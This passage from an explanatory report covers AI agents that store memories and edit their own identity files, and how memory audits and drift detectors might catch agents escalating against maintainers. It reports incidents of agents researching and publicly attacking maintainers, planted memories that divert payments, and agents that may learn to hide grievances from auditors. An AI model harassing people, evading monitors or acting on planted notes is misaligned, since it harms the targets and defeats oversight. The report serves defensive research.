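Restoring the careful description undid only about a third of the change, leaving 68% in place ((5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68). By analogy, if a user deletes the instruction "Don't stand down", the agent could still act on memories it saved while that instruction was in place.

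But the memories came from conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence. An agent with the careful description might also have learned to be decisive from those conversations, but Tallam didn't test one. In a follow-up with two other models, Tallam used a fixed set of neutral technical questions and answers as the memory. As before, restoring the original description left most of the measured change in place. But answers with the original description and the neutral memories were about as far from the starting point as answers with the decisive description alone. The measured change may simply be the effect of adding any text.

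### Hostility that fades and hostility that grows

A simple illustrative model helps to separate the possibilities. Let *h* be an agent's hostility at the start of a session and *h′* its hostility at the start of the next:

$$h' = k\,h + s$$

Here *s* is the hostility added by a rejection during the session, and *k* is the factor by which existing hostility carries over. If *k* is below 1, old hostility fades, and under constant rejection total hostility approaches *s*/(1 − *k*), the level at which *h′* equals *h*. With *s* = 1 and *k* = 0.8, that level is 5. If *k* is above 1, hostility grows without limit, even after the rejections stop.

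The table starts from zero hostility. The agent receives one rejection in each of ten sessions and none after that.

| *k* | After 5 rejections | After all 10 | 5 quiet sessions later | 10 quiet sessions later | 20 quiet sessions later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 41.3 | 107.2 |

All three agents become more hostile while the rejections continue, so an observer who saw only that period could easily confuse them. The agents differ in the quiet sessions, when nobody provokes them. An agent that was only reacting to rejection calms down, while an agent with *k* above 1 becomes even more hostile.

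*k* can exceed 1 only if old hostile entries lead the agent to write new ones. Suppose a hostile entry has a 50% chance of reaching the next session and, when it does, leads the agent to write an average of 1.6 equally hostile entries. Then *k* is 0.5 × 1.6, or 0.8. If the agent copies such entries into a file that loads more often, and the chance rises to 70%, *k* becomes 1.12. Changing where the agent saves its notes could therefore make hostility grow instead of fade, even with the same model and maintainers.

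Other people's reactions can have the same effect. If each point of hostility provokes enough extra refusals to add 0.3 points, an agent with a *k* of 0.8 behaves as if its *k* were 1.1. Its hostility would still fade if everyone left it alone, but it keeps provoking new refusals.

The mathematical model is too simple in several ways. Hostility can't grow forever, because the language model's training and the agent's permissions limit what the agent will and can do, so it would eventually level off. Change may also come in jumps, as it did for the customer service agent that received one high rating. And *k* is unlikely to be constant, since it would depend on the language model, the files and whether the agent meets the same person again.

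No one appears to have measured *k* for hostility. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests threats building up over several sessions. The review covers security attacks, so it could have missed research on agents' temperament. Tallam's 0.68 measures how much decisiveness survived a single repair, so it isn't a value of *k*, which is how much hostility passes from each session to the next.

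*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes agents with adjustable emotional inertia. Agents with moderate inertia gradually recovered from a disturbance, while those with very strong inertia got stuck in one emotional state. But the researchers set the level of inertia themselves, so the results can't show how much inertia an agent would have if it simply kept notes.

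To measure *k*, a researcher could reject an agent's work for several sessions, then run several more without rejections, letting the agent save and reload its own notes throughout. The ratio of hostility in one rejection-free session to hostility in the session before it would estimate *k*. A second group of agents with erased notes would show how much hostility the model displays without them.

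### Reflection that leads to restraint

Reflection can also keep *k* below 1. An agent that reviews an attack may conclude that the attack was unfair, as MJ Rathbun did in its apology, although other people had prompted that apology.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) offers the broadest evidence that self-editing need not make agents worse. Six models started with an empty system prompt and could rewrite it repeatedly, test each draft in conversation and decide when to stop. Stroganov asked the model to become better in some runs and happier in others, and set no goal in the rest. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts of all six models. They were still there in a GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to 101 versions.

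The models differed most in whether they stopped. Two Claude models ended every run themselves, usually after a few versions, while GPT-4o stopped in one of nine runs. GPT-4o also rejected 3.6% of its own drafts, compared with 71.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-4o called a new version a "remarkable evolution" when the changes were mostly to adjectives and headings.

These results are reassuring about models that edit their own prompts without conflict. But none of the models were rejected or started with a combative description, and Stroganov compared the text of the prompts rather than the models' later behavior. An agent whose prompt praises honesty can still write an unfair post. MJ Rathbun wrote one even though its identity file had a rule against being an asshole.

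Two simulations included more conflict. In *MicroVerse* (2026), agents with assigned personalities could revise their own profiles. In a pilot, 27 of the 111 boundaries they added concerned self-deception. In a separate study, agents with ruthless personalities made a few changes that favoured others. *MicroVerse* reports these changes without claiming that reflection caused them. In *PsychoAgent* (2026), the weight of negative memories after reflection fell from 0.88 to 0.52 in one simulated character, but only from 0.67 to 0.64 in another. The calmer character had played down the conflict and steered the conversation towards recipes, which looks more like avoidance than forgiveness.

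Records of restraint may also help. When Zhao and colleagues' agents stored cases in which they had declined harmful tasks, they behaved more safely but also began to decline harmless ones. An agent that recorded each time it left a maintainer alone might become less aggressive, but it might also eventually stop sending useful fixes.

A one-sentence instruction on how to use memories can also reduce their influence. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules and to decide independently. The coding agent then declined 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4% but still well below its original 99.4%. In cases with misleading histories, the share of harmful choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

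### Locking the identity file

The simplest protection is to stop the agent from editing its identity file. Wilson and colleagues did this with all thirteen of their agents, citing the matplotlib case. OpenClaw's rule that the agent should report its edits only helps if the agent follows it and the user reads the notice. MJ Rathbun's operator didn't know when some of the most combative lines had appeared.

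An agent that can't write "I don't back down" in a locked SOUL.md can still write "Don't back down" under lessons in AGENTS.md, which also loads in every session. If the operator wrote the combative lines in SOUL.md, the lock would also prevent the agent from removing them after learning that they cause trouble.

Allowing edits but requiring approval keeps the useful ones. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals mainly with robots, recommends an independent release process for lasting changes that come from reflection. Before accepting a change, reviewers would replay the incident that prompted it and test the changed agent on both dangerous and harmless tasks. They would also keep earlier versions so they could undo the change. The mechanism that proposed the change should not be its only judge. GPT-4o's approval of nearly all its own drafts supports this last rule.

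A reviewer could test an edit to an identity file by giving the old and new versions of the agent the same closed pull request and comparing their replies. This is better than only reading the edit, because a line like "stand up for good work" sounds harmless but could still change how the agent treats a refusal. The reviewer should run the test with the agent's real memories loaded, since the same line may have a different effect on an agent whose memory file is full of grievances.

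A scaffold might let an agent add a limit on its own conduct immediately, such as "Ask before posting about a named person", and hold all other edits to its self-description for approval. But an agent can phrase an aggressive rule as a limit, for example "Never let a maintainer dismiss my work". The scaffold would therefore need to check each edit against a short list of permitted limits rather than rely on the agent's own label.

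Review also has to catch small changes that add up. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes another agent system, acknowledges having no way to detect when a repeatedly edited SOUL.md has drifted from the agent's original role. Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss a slow change, so a reviewer should also compare each version with the one the user first approved.

Delay makes the repair less effective if existing hostility produces more. Suppose restoring the identity file leaves 68% of an agent's hostility in place, as it did for decisiveness in Tallam's first experiment. With *k* at 1.1, the agent would return to its previous level after four sessions, even without another rejection. When restoring the file, the user would also have to correct the lessons and notes written under the old description.

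## Whether a memory audit could give early warning

In a memory audit, a person or program checks an agent's stored memory for signs that the agent may cause trouble. Reviewing edits to an identity file is one example. To give early warning, an audit has to distinguish the few agents that will escalate from the many that won't, while there is still time to act. No published study appears to have tested whether auditing an agent's own notes about past rejections can do this.

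### Six signs an auditor might look for

Suppose an agent contributes to a software library that reads tide gauges, and a maintainer named Dana keeps closing its pull requests. The table lists six kinds of memory entry that might worry an auditor, each with a harmless explanation.

| Candidate sign | Sample entry | Harmless explanation | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated entries about one person | "Dana again. Fourth closure, see 3, 8 and 11 June." | Dana reviews most of the project's code | Conjecture |
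| Guesses at motive | "Dana closes these because she feels threatened." | The agent never acts on the guess | One case, in public posts |
| Research into a person | "Listed Dana's merged changes since 2023. Two look hypocritical." | The agent is learning what Dana accepts | Two cases |
| A plan that depends on the next refusal | "If Dana closes this one too, publish the comparison." | The user asked for the comparison | Two cases, one plan carried out |
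| Combative edits to the identity file | "I don't back down when a reviewer is wrong." | The user wanted firmer technical opinions | Experiment with fixed identity files, none with edits |
| Loss of a stopping rule | "Get the tide fix merged", where the earlier version added "but don't contact Dana again" | The user lifted the rule | Experiments on related tasks |

The loss of a stopping rule is the warning sign with the best experimental support. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* and *Lost in Context Compaction* both found that summaries often drop such rules. An explicit prohibition usually stopped Mythos 5's simulated attack on a maintainer, which is evidence that a rule's presence matters. But nobody has shown that agents that lose a rule about a person go on to pressure that person.

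Research on a target and conditional plans have both appeared in real incidents. MJ Rathbun searched Shambaugh's record before attacking him, and Mythos 5's summary described its target's habits and set out what to do if no reply came. Mythos 5 carried out its plan, but MJ Rathbun apparently never made the appeal to other maintainers that it had included in its published next steps.

The evidence for treating guesses at motive as a warning sign comes from text the agent published. Willison noted that MJ Rathbun's post accused Shambaugh of prejudice, but nobody outside knows whether the agent's private notes did too. No experiment has tested combative edits an agent makes after a refusal. Repeated entries about one person are a plausible sign because they make a grievance easier to recall, but no known case supports this.

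The incidents are also a biased sample. People examined these agents because they had already done something wrong, and nobody has counted the agents that researched a maintainer and then submitted a better patch. Without that count, an auditor can't tell how much a warning sign raises the risk.

### Comparing versions of the files

By comparing saved versions of an agent's files, a program can detect missing rules and new combative lines that an auditor couldn't identify from today's files alone. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, if Git, a program that records successive versions of files, is installed, a new workspace automatically becomes a Git repository. But Git records a version only when someone commits it, and OpenClaw leaves the timing to the user's instructions. If the agent changes a line and changes it back between two commits, the history contains neither edit.

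*MicroVerse* avoids that gap in its simulation by recording every agent's self-description at fixed intervals, even if the agent has not changed it. The program also keeps an original that the agent cannot edit. In one of its studies, snapshots every five steps produced 452 records across three groups of 25 agents. Only 8 of the 75 agent runs included any revision, so an auditor would have had few edits to read.

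Deciding what an edit means is harder. *MicroVerse* treats a removed line and an added line as versions of the same moral boundary if they share at least 80% of their distinct words and score at least 0.85 on a measure of matching sequences. Suppose an agent changes "Never post about a maintainer without asking the user first" to "Post about a maintainer without asking the user first". The two lines share nine of their ten distinct words, so the program would treat them as versions of the same boundary, even though the edit reverses the rule. An audit for refusals would need a separate check for words such as "never" and "unless".

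Counting edits can also mislead. One ruthless character in *MicroVerse* added five boundaries, but only one protected anybody else. The researchers sorted the changes by keyword and corrected some by hand, but they have not checked the categories against independent raters. They also have not shown that the edits predict what an agent does.

Some commercial products keep a more detailed record. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from and lets a developer restore an earlier version. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* adds that the record shows who performed each operation. MJ Rathbun's operator published no such record.

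### Having a language model read new entries

A second language model could review each new entry as the agent saves it. If it also gets the original GitHub thread, it can check whether the entry accurately reports what the maintainer said. It might also check whether the entry names a person, attributes a motive that the thread doesn't support, or contains a plan against someone. Separate checks like these would probably be more useful than a single hostility rating, because a person reviewing the alarm could see what caused it.

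A language model can also check for missing rules if it has a list of them. In the experiments on compaction, Claude Sonnet 5 compared each summary with the three rules in the original task and reported which were absent. An agent's scaffold could run the same check if it stored every "don't contact this person again" rule in a separate list. Whether a rule is missing is a much narrower question than whether an agent is about to escalate, and a person can easily verify the answer.

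Reading the notes will not catch everything. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that a language-model auditor reduced the spread of unwanted goals through memory but did not stop it.

### Measuring persona drift

Persona drift is an agent's gradual departure from how it is supposed to behave. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, May 2026) presents a drift detector for coding agents that forget a user's rules, repeat mistakes the user has pointed out or invent past agreements. It needs no access to the model's internal activity, so people can use it with commercial models.

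The detector doesn't read the agent's notes. It compares each of the user's prompts with two sets of sentences, one describing good working habits and the other describing known mistakes. Its score is

$$\mathrm{drift}(q) = \mathrm{score}^{+}(q) - \mathrm{score}^{-}(q)$$

Here *q* is the prompt. The first term is a weighted average of the prompt's similarity to the three closest good habits, and the second is the same average for the three closest mistakes. The agent receives an alert if the score is below −0.032 or if the prompt very closely matches any single mistake. For example, a prompt that averages 0.46 for good habits and 0.51 for mistakes scores −0.05, which triggers an alert.

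Wang measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On 100 prompts written for the test, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.92 over four rounds of changes. Most of the gain came from replacing abstract maxims with first-person sentences about specific tasks.

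The figure of 0.92 overstates how well the detector works, because the last round added ten sentences modelled on prompts the detector had just got wrong in the same test. The paper's abstract reports 0.83 on separate prompts from real coding sessions, but the section describing that test lists its results as still to come, so the 0.83 has no published breakdown.

A version for refusals could compare the agent's notes with sentences such as "I searched the maintainer's history for a double standard" and "I asked which issues are open to AI contributors". Wang's results suggest that these would work better than a maxim such as "Respect maintainers". However, nobody has tried it, and similarity scores mostly reflect the topic here, as they do when they measure distance from a reference record.

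Wang also tested whether alerts improve behavior. Six models answered 20 risky prompts with and without the alert, and a seventh model scored the answers for safety from 0 to 1. The average rose only from 0.830 to 0.840, which could be chance. The models did get better at rejecting invented past agreements, and their score rose from 0.800 to 0.871. Their score for refusing destructive commands fell from 0.848 to 0.822, which could also be chance. Wang suggests that quoting a destructive command in an alert may make the command stand out more. An alarm about a maintainer should therefore go to a person or trigger a block, since telling only the agent may do little.

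### Testing what a stored note does

All these methods assess only the text of notes, and how hostile a note sounds may not match how much it affects the agent. An auditor could test a copy of the agent. *ContextEcho* (2026) does this for persona drift in long coding sessions. It saves the state of a session and puts questions to a copy, which leaves the working agent undisturbed. It also compares the copy with one whose history is meaningless filler of similar length, to separate the effect of the history's content from that of a long prompt.

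An auditor could test how an agent handles rejection by running a copy of it in a sealed environment, closing another of its pull requests, and seeing whether it revises the patch, leaves or starts writing about the maintainer. This would test the agent's memory, identity file and model together, but would not show which stored note caused the behavior. The test would need repeating whenever the files changed.

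In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how each recalled note affects the agent's next action. They built the system for planted attacks, in which an outsider gets a harmful instruction into an agent's memory. In one example, an agent booking a flight recalls five notes. The most suspicious-looking note is harmless, while a routine-looking one makes the agent send the payment to an attacker. Only changing the routine-looking note prevents the theft.

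The researchers first collected training examples in five steps.

1. They stopped the agent just before an action and saved its state.
2. A language model rewrote one recalled note, taking out any suspected harmful instruction but keeping the ordinary facts.
3. The agent continued from the saved state twice, once with the original note and once with the rewritten one.
4. The researchers recorded whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or let the agent complete a task it would otherwise have failed.
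5. They repeated the comparison three times and kept the majority answer to each of the four questions.

Running every note twice would be too slow in normal use, so they trained a small language model to predict the four answers from the information available before the agent acts. The note's risk is the highest of the four predicted probabilities. If that risk passes a threshold, another model rewrites the note before the agent sees it. In a grievance note, the rewrite might keep "Dana closed the pull request" and remove "because she feels threatened".

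The researchers tested the system on three sets of planted memories, with three different models running the agent. The table compares the system's results with those of Claude Opus 5, the best of the language models they asked to rate the same notes.

| Method | AUROC | Harmful notes caught when 10% of harmless notes also trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| DriftGuard | 0.77–0.94 | 48–73% |
| Claude Opus 5, given a few examples | 0.68–0.85 | 33–56% |

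These are good results for a hard task, but most alarms can still be false. In one of the nine tests, about 4.1% of the recalled notes were harmful, and DriftGuard caught 55% of them. Out of 10,000 recalled notes, it would catch about 227 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 959 others, so only 19% of its alarms would be correct.

What is happening when the agent recalls a note also matters. When the researchers withheld the record of the agent's earlier actions, AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.86 in one set of tests. A grievance note about Dana may likewise be harmless while the agent is fixing a test but risky when Dana closes another pull request. A nightly audit of the file would miss that difference.

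Nobody has tested DriftGuard on an agent's own notes about refusals, and several features would need to change for that use. It was trained on attacks that researchers could create in large numbers, whereas a version for refusals would need many examples of notes that led to escalation. It also changes only one note at a time. If an agent recalls four complaints about Dana, and any one of them is enough to provoke an angry post, rewriting one wouldn't prevent the post, so DriftGuard could rate all four as safe. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture such interactions.

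*MemAudit* (2026) also addresses planted memories, but it looks for the responsible notes after harm has occurred. It could therefore help an operator repair an agent after an attack on a maintainer, but it gives no early warning. According to the paper, false alarms could remove useful memories, and an aggressive filter might erase notes that are merely unusual.

### How many alarms would be real

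Even an accurate audit will produce mostly false alarms if few agents ever escalate. Take an invented population of 10,000 agents, of which 10 will escalate. An audit detects 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It raises 8 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so about 8 of 208 alarms, or 3.8%, are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

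where *b* is the share of agents that will escalate, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

| Change to the example | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 200 | 3.8% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |
| False alarms fall to 0.2% | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| 100 agents will escalate instead of 10 | 80 | 198 | 29% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold would make an alarm much more reliable, but catching the last two dangerous agents would barely help. An auditor could reduce false alarms by requiring two signs before raising an alarm, though this helps less if the signs tend to occur together. If a second sign appeared in 80% of the real cases and 30% of the false ones, about 6 real and 60 false alarms would remain.

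Repeating the audit adds false alarms. If the 2% chance applied separately each day, about 45% of harmless agents would trigger at least one alarm within 30 days. In practice, the same agents would probably trigger it repeatedly, so the share would be lower, but a developer should report false alarms per agent per month as well as per check.

The value of such an alarm depends on how operators respond to it. In the basic example, they would have to respond to 26 alarms to find one real case. If each response meant reading a queued comment for two minutes, that would take 52 minutes, which is worthwhile if it prevents a public attack. But if the response were to erase the agent's memory, 25 harmless agents would lose theirs for every agent that was going to escalate. Without their records of past refusals, the harmless agents might start asking again.

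Requiring approval for posts about named people doesn't depend on prediction, so a memory audit is more useful for harm the rule doesn't cover, or for choosing which posts to check when one person can't read them all.

### When a warning would come too late

MJ Rathbun's attack came within about two hours of its pull request. An audit that runs once a day at a fixed time has about an 8% chance of falling within any given two-hour period. Even if the audit ran in that period and raised an alarm, somebody would still have to read it and intervene.

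An audit could give warning sooner if it ran whenever the agent saved a note or was about to act. DriftGuard added an average of 1.5 seconds per task in its tests, compared with 8.5 seconds for a language model that read the recalled notes directly. But an early audit helps only if the agent's files already contain signs of trouble. In the matplotlib case, the earliest known accusation against Shambaugh is in the attack itself. The agent may not have written a private note beforehand. If it didn't, the only warning in its files would have been the combative lines in its identity file, provided they were already there.

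Memory audits are better suited to campaigns that develop over hours or days than to immediate reactions, because slower disputes leave more time to catch a plan before the agent acts on it. In the Mythos 5 incident, a program reading each summary could have caught the planned pull request before the maintainer received the code.

### What a clean memory file can hide

A memory audit could miss a plan that the agent works out in its reasoning and carries out in the same session without saving it, or one that it saves somewhere the auditor doesn't look. OpenClaw keeps session transcripts and standing intentions in a database outside the workspace, so an auditor who receives only a copy of the workspace will miss them. An agent's public blog can also act as memory. A complete audit would have to cover every place from which text can return to the agent's context.

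Calm notes don't guarantee calm behavior either. Mythos 5's summary was businesslike, and in the Gemma experiments internal frustration signals predicted rule-breaking when the visible wording did not. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that training may lead models to develop internal machinery that emulates parts of human psychology. An auditor who sees only text can't measure it. A note such as "Monday: if closed, contact Dana's employer" should therefore count for more than an insult, because it names an action and a target.

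An agent may also learn what triggers an alarm, even without intending to deceive. If a user scolds the agent every time it writes about a maintainer's motives, it might record the lesson "keep notes factual", which would probably be an improvement. But it might also stop writing accusations while continuing to research the maintainer. The audit would then show progress even though the maintainer was no safer. Detectors like Nautilus Compass, which show the model the sentences that triggered the alert, would make the triggers easier to learn.

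No one seems to have measured how quickly this would happen with notes about refusals. A cautious operator could keep the audit's results out of the agent's context, store copies of the files where the agent can't edit them, and check the agent's public conduct as well as its notes. Rewarding an agent for passing the audit would be a mistake, because it would encourage harmless-looking notes whether or not the agent's behavior improved.

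### Who can look

An agent's operator is best placed to audit it but may have little reason to do so. OpenClaw stores the workspace on the machine where the agent runs and advises users to keep it private. New memory files are readable only by the account that created them. A setting lets the operator share some generated files, such as MEMORY.md, with other trusted users of the machine, but daily notes stay private. Those users might therefore not see a grievance note until it reached long-term memory.

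An operator as hands-off as MJ Rathbun's would probably ignore a warning, and warning an operator who had ordered an attack would be useless.

Model providers process the text sent to them, but each may see only part of an agent's history. The Shamblog reports that MJ Rathbun's operator switched between providers so that no single company could see the agent's full history. A maintainer sees even less. Until the operator came forward, Shambaugh could see only the agent's public activity.

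Maintainers can still watch for public signs, such as repeated requests, comments that discuss a reviewer instead of the code, or a blog post about the last refusal. GitHub could compare an account's behavior across projects. These checks don't require access to private files, but they find escalation only once part of it is visible.

Giving outsiders access to memory would create privacy and security risks. USER.md may describe the user's relationships and current projects, and other notes may contain passwords or an employer's unpublished code. The files may also hold information about the maintainer, especially if the agent has researched that person. Sending all the files to an outside auditor would share this information with the auditor and any company that runs the auditing model.

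Running the auditor on the operator's machine would reduce the exposure, because the notes could stay there while the auditor reported only that an alarm occurred and which sign caused it. An outsider would still have to trust the operator to run the auditor and not alter its results. Removing private text from old versions also protects people, but it can destroy evidence of how a grievance developed. A reasonable compromise is to remove the text but record when the entry changed, who changed it and which sign it had triggered.

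### A study that would measure predictive value

A useful study would start following agents before anyone knows which will escalate. Researchers could run several thousand agents, based on several language models, on simulated software projects where other models play the maintainers. Each agent would keep its own notes over about 20 sessions. The agents would need realistic ways to respond to a refusal, including revising the code, leaving, appealing, publishing criticism, making threats and using a second account. The simulation would run in a sealed environment so that no real maintainer could be harmed.

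The researchers would assign refusals at random, so that some agents had most of their work accepted and others had most of it rejected. They would save every file after each change and at fixed intervals, and keep the copies out of the agents' reach. Before each new decision from a maintainer, the audit would score the agent using only what it had written so far. Raters who had not seen the notes or the scores would then judge whether the agent had moved to a harsher tactic.

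A study of 3,200 agents could be large enough. If 2% of them escalated, researchers could use those 64 cases to estimate a detection rate of 80% to within about 10 percentage points, and the other 3,136 agents to estimate a false-alarm rate of 2% to within about half a point. Escalation may be much rarer in ordinary use, so the researchers might have to include combative identity files or unusually harsh refusals to reach 2%. They would then have to recalculate what share of alarms would be real at more realistic escalation rates, and check that the signs also worked for agents with ordinary identity files.

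The audit should also predict escalation better than a simple baseline that uses only the number of refusals, the language model and the original identity file. An agent with ten refusals will write more about maintainers than an agent with one. If it is also more likely to escalate, repeated entries about one person will appear to predict escalation even if they don't improve on a prediction from the number of refusals alone. The main result should be how much the notes improve on the baseline when tested on language models and projects that weren't used to develop the audit.

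For each real alarm, the researchers should report how much time passed and how many actions the agent took between the alarm and the harmful act. They should also count cases in which the agent escalated without writing any of the six signs. Otherwise an audit could look successful only because it was judged on agents that wrote revealing notes.

To test whether a note causes escalation or only predicts it, the researchers could copy an agent just before its next rejection and replace the flagged note in the copy with a neutral record of the same event. If the copy escalates as much as the original, the note can still be a useful warning, but rewriting it won't prevent the attack. They should also replace all the notes about that maintainer at once, since changing one at a time would miss their combined effects.

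A separate group of agents should receive the audit's alerts over many sessions. If their notes became milder while their treatment of maintainers stayed the same, the agents would have learned to avoid the alarm. Researchers could then follow volunteers' agents in ordinary use, with the auditor running locally and reporting only the alarms, their timing and any public escalation.
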